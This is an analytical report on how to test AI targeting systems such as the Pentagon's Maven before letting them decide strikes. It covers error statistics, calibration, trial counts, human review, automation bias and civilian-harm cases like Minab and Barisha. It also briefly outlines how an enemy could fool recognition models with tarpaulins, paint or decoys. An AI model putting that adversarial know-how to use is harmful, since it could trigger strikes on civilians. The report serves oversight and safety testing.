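Requiring two sensors to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a camera and a radar each scan 100 launchers and 9,900 other vehicles, and each finds 95 percent of the launchers with a 1 percent false alarm rate. If the sensors' mistakes are unrelated, the pair finds about 90 launchers and wrongly marks only one other vehicle, which raises precision from 49 to about 99 percent. But the mistakes are probably related, since a water tanker looks like a long metal cylinder on wheels to both sensors. A tester therefore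 has to measure the pair's error rate directly instead of multiplying the two sensors' separate rates.

The system's confidence figures need a separate test. A standing order might allow strikes only when the software is at least 90 percent confident, but that limit protects nobody if the figures are wrong. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that a US Air Force targeting algorithm had a stated success rate of 90 percent when the real rate was nearer 25 percent. An officer who relied on the stated rate would expect 10 mistakes in 100 strikes, when there would be about 75.

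Testers can check whether the software's confidence scores match its accuracy by collecting all the objects it labelled with about 90 percent confidence, counting how many labels were right, and doing the same at 80 percent, 70 percent and so on. A less accurate system may still be usable if its confidence scores are reliable, because it can pass the low-confidence cases to a person.

### What the public knows about Maven's accuracy

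The best-known figures on Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary on the DeepLearning.AI website, says Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps. It also says that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate dropped in other environments.

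These figures are out of date, and they were incomplete when published. If they give the share of real targets found, Maven missed 40 of every 100 launchers and the analysts missed 16, but the summary doesn't give a false alarm rate for either. In the example above, a system that finds 60 launchers has a precision of 38 percent if its false alarm rate is 1 percent, and 98 percent if the rate is 0.01 percent. So software that scores 60 percent could be very dangerous to use unsupervised, or it could rarely pick the wrong vehicle.

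Users had mixed opinions too. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, gave the Maven Smart System a "C". An experienced user's grade is some evidence, but it covers the whole platform, and he may have marked the system down for reasons unrelated to how well it recognises a launcher.

Maven has since spread well beyond the desert. Manson discussed with The Wire China how it got from there to the South China Sea. We can't tell from the old figures how the change of setting affected its accuracy. A ship on open water may be easier to spot than a truck under trees, but a naval auxiliary may be harder to tell from a merchant ship than a tank is from a car.

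There seems to be no newer public figure. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) lists how well AI performs on the battlefield among the open questions of the war with Iran. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. In an NPR interview (Burnett and Kelly, 2026), Manson said she had heard the claim that the potential for error can be limited fairly well, but she thought this needed continual testing.

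Accuracy has probably improved since 2024, given how quickly image recognition and AI in general have advanced. Lawfare's review of Manson's book cautiously suggests that after a few more years of improvement, the boasts about Maven could look premature rather than false. The military may also have good figures that it keeps secret. But a department that wants to drop human approval could show its error rates to reviewers with security clearances without making them public.

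### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the Pentagon claims that the system picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 decisions. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can rule out, at the usual 95 percent level, any failure rate for which that chance is below 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

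Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. If one trial fails, the first claim requires about 4,700 trials in total, and if two fail, it requires about 6,300.

Small demonstrations prove much less than they seem to. In the Ukrainian ministry's trial of AI-guided drones, each company had up to three attempts. Three hits out of three are still compatible, at the same 95 percent level, with a drone that misses 63 percent of the time. (The 3/*n* shortcut breaks down for so few trials, so this comes from the full formula.)

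Developers can also pass the test by repeating it enough times. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 decisions has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If its developer makes a trivial change after each failed run and starts again, the chance that at least one of ten runs is error-free is about 40 percent. Whoever judges the result needs to know about the failed runs too. Good systems can also fail the test. One that errs on average once in 10,000 decisions has about a one in four chance of making at least one error in 3,000 trials.

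The rule requires independent trials. Three thousand frames from one video of one tanker are close to a single trial, because whatever causes an error in the first frame will probably cause it in the rest. When trials come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, survey statisticians count each trial as 1/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) of an independent one. With 100 images from each of 30 sites and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 images count as about 275 independent trials, so a run with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 1.1 percent.

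The trials also have to resemble the real work. The false alarm rate is fairly easy to measure, because any road camera records thousands of harmless vehicles a day. Misses are harder to measure because pictures of the enemy's missiles are scarce, so developers also use synthetic images generated from real ones. These are useful for training, but 3,000 trials without a failure on synthetic launchers put an upper limit on the failure rate only for synthetic launchers.

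Running the system silently alongside commanders would give better evidence. The software would record what it would have struck and when, while people continued to make the decisions, and testers would compare the two afterwards. At the pace of the war with Iran, testers would have 3,000 approved strikes to compare in about nine days.

Testing the software only on approved strikes would be too easy, because analysts have already rejected mistaken targets such as water tankers. The test has to include everything the software would have hit, including what people rejected. The software can also agree with the commander and still be wrong. If both relied on the same outdated map, the test would count a strike that destroyed a school as a success. Testers need to establish what each target was from other evidence, such as later footage or reports from people on the ground.

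Even a well-proven error rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be good enough. At 340 strikes a day, it would mean a wrong strike about every three days, or about 13 over the 38 days for which the Pentagon has published a total. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often people make the same mistakes.

### When a good result stops applying

A recognition model learns which patterns in its training images go with which label. If most of those images show launchers on sand, the model may have learned to recognize launchers, dark shapes on a pale background, or both. Either would let it score well in the desert. Recognizing dark shapes on a pale background wouldn't help in a forest, and nobody can tell from the desert score how much the model relied on it.

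Weather and season change the pictures in the same way. Snow covers the outline of a vehicle, low sun stretches its shadow, and cloud can leave the system with radar alone. Even a new viewing angle can matter, which is one reason training pictures are scarce. Developers of self-driving cars can photograph a pedestrian from every side, but developers of military systems can't do that with a Russian surface-to-air missile. The 3/*n* limit applies only to the mix of conditions that the testers drew their trials from. A force that tested in July and wants to fire in January has to test again, or at least test enough winter cases to see whether the errors have changed.

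A software update meant to improve a system can also make it worse. A new version trained on snow, for example, may do better in snow but worse on a type of bus that the old version handled well. The Department of Defense requires testing after changes to a fielded system to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse, and monitoring to catch changes in design or surroundings that call for further tests. It also wants developers to show that they can rapidly reprogram the software on new data, but frequent updates leave less time to test each version. If a team updates its model every 90 days, the length of Maven's original sprints, 3,000 trials per version means about 33 a day without a break. That is manageable with recorded video but hard to imagine with live exercises.

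A system can get worse at identifying targets even if nobody changes its software. In a report on how federal agencies buy AI, GAO (the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress) lists concerns that vendors may train models on flawed data and that performance may degrade over time. Performance could degrade quickly in a war if the enemy paints its trucks, brings older launchers out of storage, or starts moving missiles in commercial lorries.

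Enemy deception undermines test results the most, because failures can no longer be assumed to occur at random. Suppose the software errs once in 1,000 ordinary cases, always when a vehicle carries a certain tarpaulin. Once the enemy discovers this, they can put that tarpaulin on every launcher. If the software is open-source or a commercial product, the enemy can get a copy and test millions of patterns on it without risking any vehicles.

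An enemy can deceive a targeting system with camouflage, which raises the miss rate, or with decoys, which waste missiles. It is worse if the enemy makes civilian or allied vehicles look like targets, because the attacker may then strike civilians or allies. US Senator Gallego (2026) raised this worry in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, after a presidential memorandum of June 5 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. He fears that adversaries might exploit hastily fielded systems to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths, because a country that hosts American bases might then close them. He also asked what would offset the risks if the updated directive shortened testing.

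The 2023 directive already lists spoofing, jamming and decoys among the causes of failure, and it calls for realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries". But it contains no numerical limit on errors. Systems must inspire "sufficient confidence", and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing wrong engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Omitting a numerical limit is reasonable for a policy that covers everything from ship guns to loitering munitions, but somebody still has to set one for each system.

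Testers can't put a 95 percent confidence limit on how often an enemy will fool the system, because they can't sample the tricks the enemy will use in the future. A department can instead hire a team to attack the system, give the team the software and a fixed amount of time, and report to its reviewers how long the team took to break it. If five engineers with a month and some paint can make a bus look like a launcher, successful trials on a test range with no adversary are weak evidence that the system will identify targets reliably in war.

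### Recognising a launcher does not make it lawful to strike

A strike may be unlawful even when the system has correctly recognised a launcher, which this report has so far counted as a success. The crew may be standing beside it with their hands up, or they may be too badly wounded to fight. The launcher may be a wreck that children have been climbing on, or it may be parked against a hospital wall.

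This lowers the precision that matters, which is the share of proposed strikes that would be lawful. In the better version of the example, the software marks 95 launchers and ten other vehicles. If ten of the launchers are in places or conditions that rule out a strike, only 85 of the 105 proposed strikes would be lawful, so precision falls from 91 to 81 percent even though the software has made no more labelling errors.

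Representative testing is bad at finding these errors because the situations are rare. Suppose a crew tries to surrender in one engagement out of 1,000. A test of 3,000 representative engagements will contain about three surrenders. If the system makes no errors, the test report will list 3,000 clean trials, but the three surrenders will show only that the system gets surrender wrong less than 63 percent of the time. Testers need to stage surrenders, wounded crews and ambulances far more often than they occur, and count the results for each separately. About 300 clean trials of surrender would lower that limit to 1 percent.

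Some protection comes from lists instead of recognition. Maven's display outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. A list can work well for a long-established hospital but works badly for a clinic that has just opened in a garage. The list therefore needs its own test, in which people visit or photograph a random sample of sites to check whether the entries are still true. The school in Minab had once been inside a naval base's perimeter, and even a perfect recognition model could have correctly identified the building without detecting that its use had changed.

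Testers also need to know the right answer in each case. A photograph taken from close by settles whether an object is a launcher. Whether to strike a launcher when the strike might also kill four civilians is a judgement about military value and expected harm, and experienced lawyers may disagree. If the graders disagree about one case in 20, no test can show that the machine errs less than once in 1,000, because nobody knows which of its answers on the disputed cases were errors.

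### Who would do the testing

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic tests and judges whether the systems in the Director's remit have met them. The armed services run tests and monitor the systems they field. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over Maven's oversight in 2026, issues guidance on testing the AI in weapons, so it now helps set the rules for checking a flagship programme it has to deliver.

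GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reviews how the department carries out its policy of "responsible AI", meaning AI that is safe, lawful and trustworthy enough for soldiers to rely on. It says the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and it describes Maven as a flagship project. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to build trust in such systems through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

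EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025, asking each about one AI project. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI.

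The six offices that found risks may simply have tested competently, while an office that found none may have a harmless project or may not have looked. The answers on monitoring are more troubling for anyone who wants to let AI decide when to fire. A good test result becomes outdated when the season, the software or the enemy changes, and without monitoring nobody will know that it has.

GAO warns that its ten projects can't represent all 378, and the published answers don't show how Maven would have scored. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that some projects were at an early stage and that the principles come from a memo and aren't binding rules. Most of the offices had taken at least first steps to follow them.

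CDAO officials told GAO that they probably would not fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026. A council where the services were meant to share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four components said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that time. The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs, but it had done neither by October 22.

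Hegseth's argument that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment" may hold for software that drafts reports, but it is much weaker for software that fires. A commander who can't trust a weapon near his own troops will leave it switched off, so the military loses the speed anyway. Owen Daniels of CSET made a similar point to Military Times, saying that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations.

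The military also has trouble testing systems that don't rely on AI. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), on the news site Military.com, covers another GAO report, which made 13 recommendations on how the services test weapons. The Defense Department agreed fully with seven and partly with five. The Navy rejected the other, which called for its test plans to include agreements on regular feedback from users. Users would probably be the first to notice if Maven started marking water tankers as targets. Air Force officials also had difficulty getting data on the T-7A training jet on time and moving the large files. Testers who can't get data on a training jet promptly will struggle to test a targeting platform that draws on more than 179 sources and runs on a contractor's software.

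### A proposed standard for each class

The standard below is the author's proposal, and no government has adopted it. For each of the four classes of fire decision, it sets a failure limit and a minimum number of clean trials, calculated with the 3/*n* rule. The limits are judgements, and a reader who thinks one is too loose can tighten it. Making a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials. Passing would show only that the system identifies targets well enough to be considered for delegation, which the law or morality may still rule out.

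| Class of decision | What counts as a failure | Failure limit | Minimum clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missiles and drones | Firing at a friendly or civil aircraft | 1 in 100,000 aircraft | 300,000 recorded flights |
| Military vehicles or ships in areas without civilians | Choosing to attack friendly forces, civilians or a crew that has surrendered | 1 in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 encounters, plus 300 staged surrenders |
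| Mobile targets among civilian traffic | Marking a civilian vehicle, or proposing a strike that reviewers find unlawful | 1 in 10,000 vehicles and 1 in 1,000 proposed strikes | 30,000 vehicles and 3,000 silent decisions |
| People and buildings in towns | Reviewers can't yet agree reliably | None possible yet | Human approval stays |

Patriot's record shows why the limit for air defence has to be so strict. Even with its two shootdowns in 2003, Patriot would have met a limit of 1 in 10,000. The stricter limit would still allow an average of 0.4 shootdowns over that war's 41,000 flights. Crews should therefore keep the decision to fire during light attacks, as in 2003, and switch to automatic fire only when missiles arrive faster than they can deal with them. Radar recordings make it practical to test the system on 300,000 flights. The recordings should come from many days and places, and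 a good share of the flights should have faulty identification signals. A system that never fired would pass this test, so testers should also require the system to engage 300 simulated or live missiles without missing one.

The limit can be looser in empty areas, where a mistake would endanger few bystanders. Striking a decoy wastes a missile but doesn't count as a failure. The trials have to match the terrain and season in the order. The order should lapse if the last check for civilians is more than a few hours old or if the system detects any civilians.

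The case of the launcher on the public road needs both kinds of evidence in the table, because recognising vehicles and judging strikes are separate skills. In the silent decisions, officers and lawyers would review each case without knowing what the software chose, using the facts that came out later. The force should also estimate the share of launchers in the traffic and suspend the order whenever precision drops below 99 percent. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, that happens when fewer than about one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher. A successful campaign might destroy enough launchers to reach that point within days, and the commander would then go back to approving each strike.

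The department cannot yet tell whether a machine makes good decisions about people and buildings in towns. Before anyone can test one, separate panels of reviewers would have to judge the same few hundred cases and agree nearly every time. For most buildings, the commander has hours to decide, so there is less need for a machine to do it.

In every class, a body independent of Palantir and the command that wants the system should run the test on cases the developers have never seen. It should record every attempt, have a team try to fool the software, and retest each new version before anyone uses it to fire.

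Once the system is in use, one confirmed wrong strike should suspend the standing order until somebody finds the cause, because the same fault may make the system misidentify the next vehicle of that type. Suspension can prevent repeated mistakes only if people learn of the first one quickly. If damage assessment takes two days and the system strikes 340 targets a day, it will strike about 680 more before anyone learns of the first mistake. The order should therefore cap each batch of strikes at the number whose results people can check before the next batch begins.

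## Comparing the machine with the human decisions it would replace

A machine that picks the wrong target once in 1,000 strikes would be much better than commanders who do so once in 100, but worse than commanders who do so once in 10,000. There seems to be no public figure for how often commanders pick the wrong target, although much of the argument for autonomous weapons depends on that rate.

### Arkin's claim

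Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known case that machines could do better. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that robots would never behave perfectly in war but could obey its laws more reliably than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure of the target. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine data from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin also expected that it wouldn't settle on an explanation early and discount whatever contradicts it, as people under stress do.

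His evidence about people included a 2006 survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's mental health team. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect.

Arkin proposed a component called an ethical governor, which sits between the software that chooses a target and the weapon. It compares each proposed shot with rules drawn from the law of war and blocks the shot unless it satisfies all of them. But the governor needs a correct description of the scene. If the recognition model labels a water tanker as a launcher, the governor will apply the rule about launchers and allow the shot, much as Patriot applied its limits to two aircraft it had misclassified. Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, made this objection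 in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), arguing that machines lack the sensing and common sense to tell civilians from fighters. Arkin accepted that the technology wasn't ready and supported a moratorium until it was.

The argument also applies better to a robot in the street than to Maven. A rifleman who hesitates may die, so a machine that can wait without that risk has a real advantage over him. The commander who approves Maven's targets usually works at a headquarters far from the target and faces no personal danger by waiting another minute. People at a headquarters still get tired and angry, and still face pressure from superiors who want the target list by midnight, so the machine keeps some of its advantage.

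A silent trial could confirm Arkin's claim if testers gave people and the machine the same information and counted the unlawful strikes each would have made. The people should be officers working at their normal pace, because comparing the machine with a rested expert who has an hour per case can make it look worse than it is. Small differences take many cases to detect. If officers choose wrongly once in 100 decisions and the machine once in 200, a tester needs about 4,700 independent decisions from each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At the pace of the war with Iran, collecting them would take about two weeks. No published study of Maven has made this comparison.

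### Three human mistakes

Investigations of past mistakes show how people go wrong, and so which mistakes a machine might avoid. They can't supply an error rate, because they cover only a few notorious strikes out of thousands.

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this. The Navy's inquiry supports a narrower claim, that Aegis recorded a plane climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code while sailors called out that it was descending and sending a military one. The inquiry attributed the sailors'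 errors to stress and to their unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected, which is the habit Arkin had in mind.

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. According to the US military's investigation, the aircraft had taken off early without the list of protected sites, and its data link then failed. The crew's coordinates for a building the Taliban had seized led to an empty field, so they looked for a building that matched the description and settled on the hospital. They read its coordinates to their headquarters a minute before firing. The headquarters had the list, but nobody there noticed that the hospital was on it. MSF phoned about 12 minutes into the attack, and the gunship kept firing for roughly 17 more minutes.

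On August 29, 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport, and the military had intelligence about a possible second attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. A drone crew followed one for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid group, and the containers he and his colleagues loaded probably held water. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He also found that the video showed a child two minutes before launch, but that viewers would have noticed the child only if they were looking for one.

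The Vincennes is the strongest case for Arkin's claim, because people there misinterpreted good data. A program that read the altitude directly would not have mistaken a climb for a dive. It would have held fire if ordered to engage only fast aircraft descending towards the ship, but it would have killed the same 290 people if ordered to engage anything from that airfield that came within ten miles and ignored radio warnings.

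The Kabul strike was also a mistake of interpretation, but a machine would have had little advantage in avoiding it. The mistake was about what the driver intended, which a recognition model would not have learned from correctly labelling the car and the containers. Anger about the airport bombing would not have affected the software, but someone would still have given it the tip about a white Corolla.

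Kunduz was mostly a failure of procedure, and it's the easiest of the three to prevent with software. A simple program could compare the aim point with the list of protected sites and lock the gun if they matched, or if nobody had loaded the list. It wouldn't need to choose targets. In Kabul, a program that searched every frame for people might have warned the crew about the child. Both programs would work with a commander still deciding when to fire, so these two cases are better evidence for letting machines veto that decision than for letting machines make it.

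Wrong data was a smaller cause of these three mistakes, and it is the cause that automation does least to remove. A machine using an outdated database entry will attack an outdated target, and may do so before anyone has a reason to doubt the entry.

### How much a reviewer adds

The value of human approval depends on how well the reviewer tells false alarms from real targets. In the earlier example, software with a 1 percent false alarm rate marked 95 launchers and 99 other vehicles. Suppose one reviewer rejects 90 percent of the false alarms and 5 percent of the launchers. A second reviewer, who is in a hurry, rejects 10 percent of the false alarms and 1 percent of the launchers.

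| Reviewer | Launchers struck | Other vehicles struck | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Careful | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Hurried | 94 | 89 | 51% |

If a reviewer rejects a share *f* of false alarms and a share *t* of real targets, review multiplies the ratio of right strikes to wrong ones by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*). The careful reviewer improves that ratio by a factor of 9.5 and the hurried one by 1.1. A force that reports only that a person approved every strike therefore omits the most important number, which is how much review improved the ratio.

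The hurried reviewer barely improves precision but still prevents about ten wrong strikes, while letting one launcher escape. That trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong strike might hit a bus, but the reviewer is a poor safeguard because 89 wrongly flagged vehicles still get through.

A force can measure *f* by adding known false targets to the queue, as airport security does when it adds images of guns to X-rays of real luggage. The test should use the same screens and time pressure as real work. It should also include vehicles that the software misidentifies, because a reviewer who sees only the image the model was given may make the same mistake for the same reason.

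### Experiments on people who take a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for automation bias on a military task. Each person looked briefly at an aircraft and decided from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then usually gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change the answer. The experimenters varied whether the advice was right and how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested.

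Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little tended to trust it too much, a tendency that levelled off among those who knew most. An hour's introduction to AI might therefore make officers worse reviewers than no training at all.

In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of the 702 people in the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, the estimated chance of changing to the wrong answer was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. The paper's headline rates, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are lower, apparently because they are shares of all the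 easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would mean that reviewers discard many real targets. That figure probably overstates the problem. The cadets' rate is based on 516 trials, nearly as many as the roughly 524 times that 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would have received AI advice. The 516 trials therefore seem to include some in which the cadet already agreed with the AI, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

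The cadets' lower automation bias is encouraging, but training may not have caused it. West Point selects its students, and they took the test three years after the public did, when many more people had used AI. In practice rounds the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, about what guessing would give, so the public had more reason to accept advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, though perhaps not all. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

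Two features of the experiment probably made people more careful than they would be with Maven. Participants identified the aircraft themselves before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, which gave them a reason to keep checking. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. If this holds for targeting, *f* will fall as the model improves, because a reviewer who has seen 500 correct detections in a row is less likely to notice that the next one is a water tanker.

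The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but such a description would have been a bad reason to trust the Air Force algorithm whose stated success rate was far too high.

Experiments outside the military suggest that adding a person can make a good system worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better on its own, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks.

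Whether a person and an AI together did better than the better of the two alone depended on which was better to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Apparently, people who knew birds well could tell when to overrule the software, while people who could barely spot a fake review overruled it at the wrong times. Clark (2024) gives this lesson the heading "Poor Performers Make Poor Supervisors" in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*.

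Maven's 2024 figures, which show analysts well ahead of the software, would make it similar to the bird example. If the models have since overtaken the analysts, Maven may now be closer to the hotel review example, and the average result would then favour removing the human reviewer. But average accuracy counts every error equally. A commander who can only refuse strikes can't add a wrong target, so the commander's own mistakes let launchers escape. Requiring the commander's approval could therefore lower the share of correct decisions and still save civilians, if it let several launchers escape but prevented a strike on a bus.

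### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The most disputed wartime account of human review concerns Lavender, a system Israel has used in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that early in the war reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that Lavender was wrong about roughly one in ten of the people it marked.

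The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that decisions took seconds was probably wrong. They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

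If Abraham's sources are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked, and reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per person would take about 206 hours. Checking only whether the target is a man would catch very few of those errors if most of the people wrongly marked were men. If the military's account is right, the analysts' own examination might have caught many more. The published accounts don't settle the matter, because neither side has said how many names reviewers rejected or how many of those rejections were correct.

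The accounts agree that people set the policy. Commanders choose the confidence level the system must reach, whether or not someone then checks each name. A machine that decided when to fire would still apply the level they chose.

### A van in Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was directed at the compound. According to Shabibi, who relies on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two farm workers, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, whom they were driving home from an olive press, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster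 NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results.

On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a person decided that it was a threat. The commander was in the middle of a dangerous raid, and a machine would not have feared an ambush, which could support Arkin's argument. But a machine ordered to stop vehicles approaching the raid would have attacked the same van unless it could recognise that the occupants were three labourers on their way home.

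Barisha also shows that better detection can cause harm that precision doesn't measure. Without Maven, nobody would have considered firing at the van, so the software led to a decision about whether to fire, which a person then got wrong. If a force notices twice as many objects and judges them no better than before, it can make twice as many mistakes while its error rate stays the same.

There may be other cases like this that nobody can identify. Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets that American aircraft struck in Iraq in February 2024. The military later admitted that one civilian had died, and Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Central Command afterwards said it "did not know" about the use of AI in those strikes.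 If the military doesn't know which strikes used AI, it can't compare their results with those of other strikes.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, tries to make a comparison anyway, using Airwars records from the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017 and the two years after. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars builds its records from military statements, news reports, photographs, social media and documents that journalists have obtained.

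Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that alleged American strikes rose from 64 before Maven to 153 afterwards, and that the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the increase in deaths came from there being more strikes. The number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, while deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If that share went from 9 of 64 strikes to 32 of 153, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

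In 2017, shortly before the software arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened this standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each, even without AI. Shabibi acknowledges these factors and says that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions nearly impossible.

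The records also have problems. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the work changed hands during the second period. The same page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely American strikes over the whole campaign since 2007. The two periods in the new analysis total 104, presumably because it counts a wider range of alleged strikes. An essay on the Somali news site Hiiraan Online warns that broad criteria can count other forces' strikes as American. However, if the criteria are narrow, secret American strikes would be missed.

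The Somalia figures are therefore weak evidence that Maven made strikes more dangerous for civilians. They are somewhat better evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, because a large improvement should have been visible unless the looser rules cancelled it out. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published a comparison to support this. A useful comparison would match strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same country and under the same rules. The Pentagon would only need to record, for each strike, whether the software proposed the target.

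### What inquiries have found about Minab

The strike on the school in Minab is the most important case because Maven was in use, people approved the strike, and the Pentagon has investigated, though it has not published the results. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in July 2026, relaying CNN, that an investigation launched in March had interviewed service members involved in the strike. Public knowledge of its findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously, mainly to CNN and Bloomberg.

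The military's main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note went into a separate system, according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's investigation.

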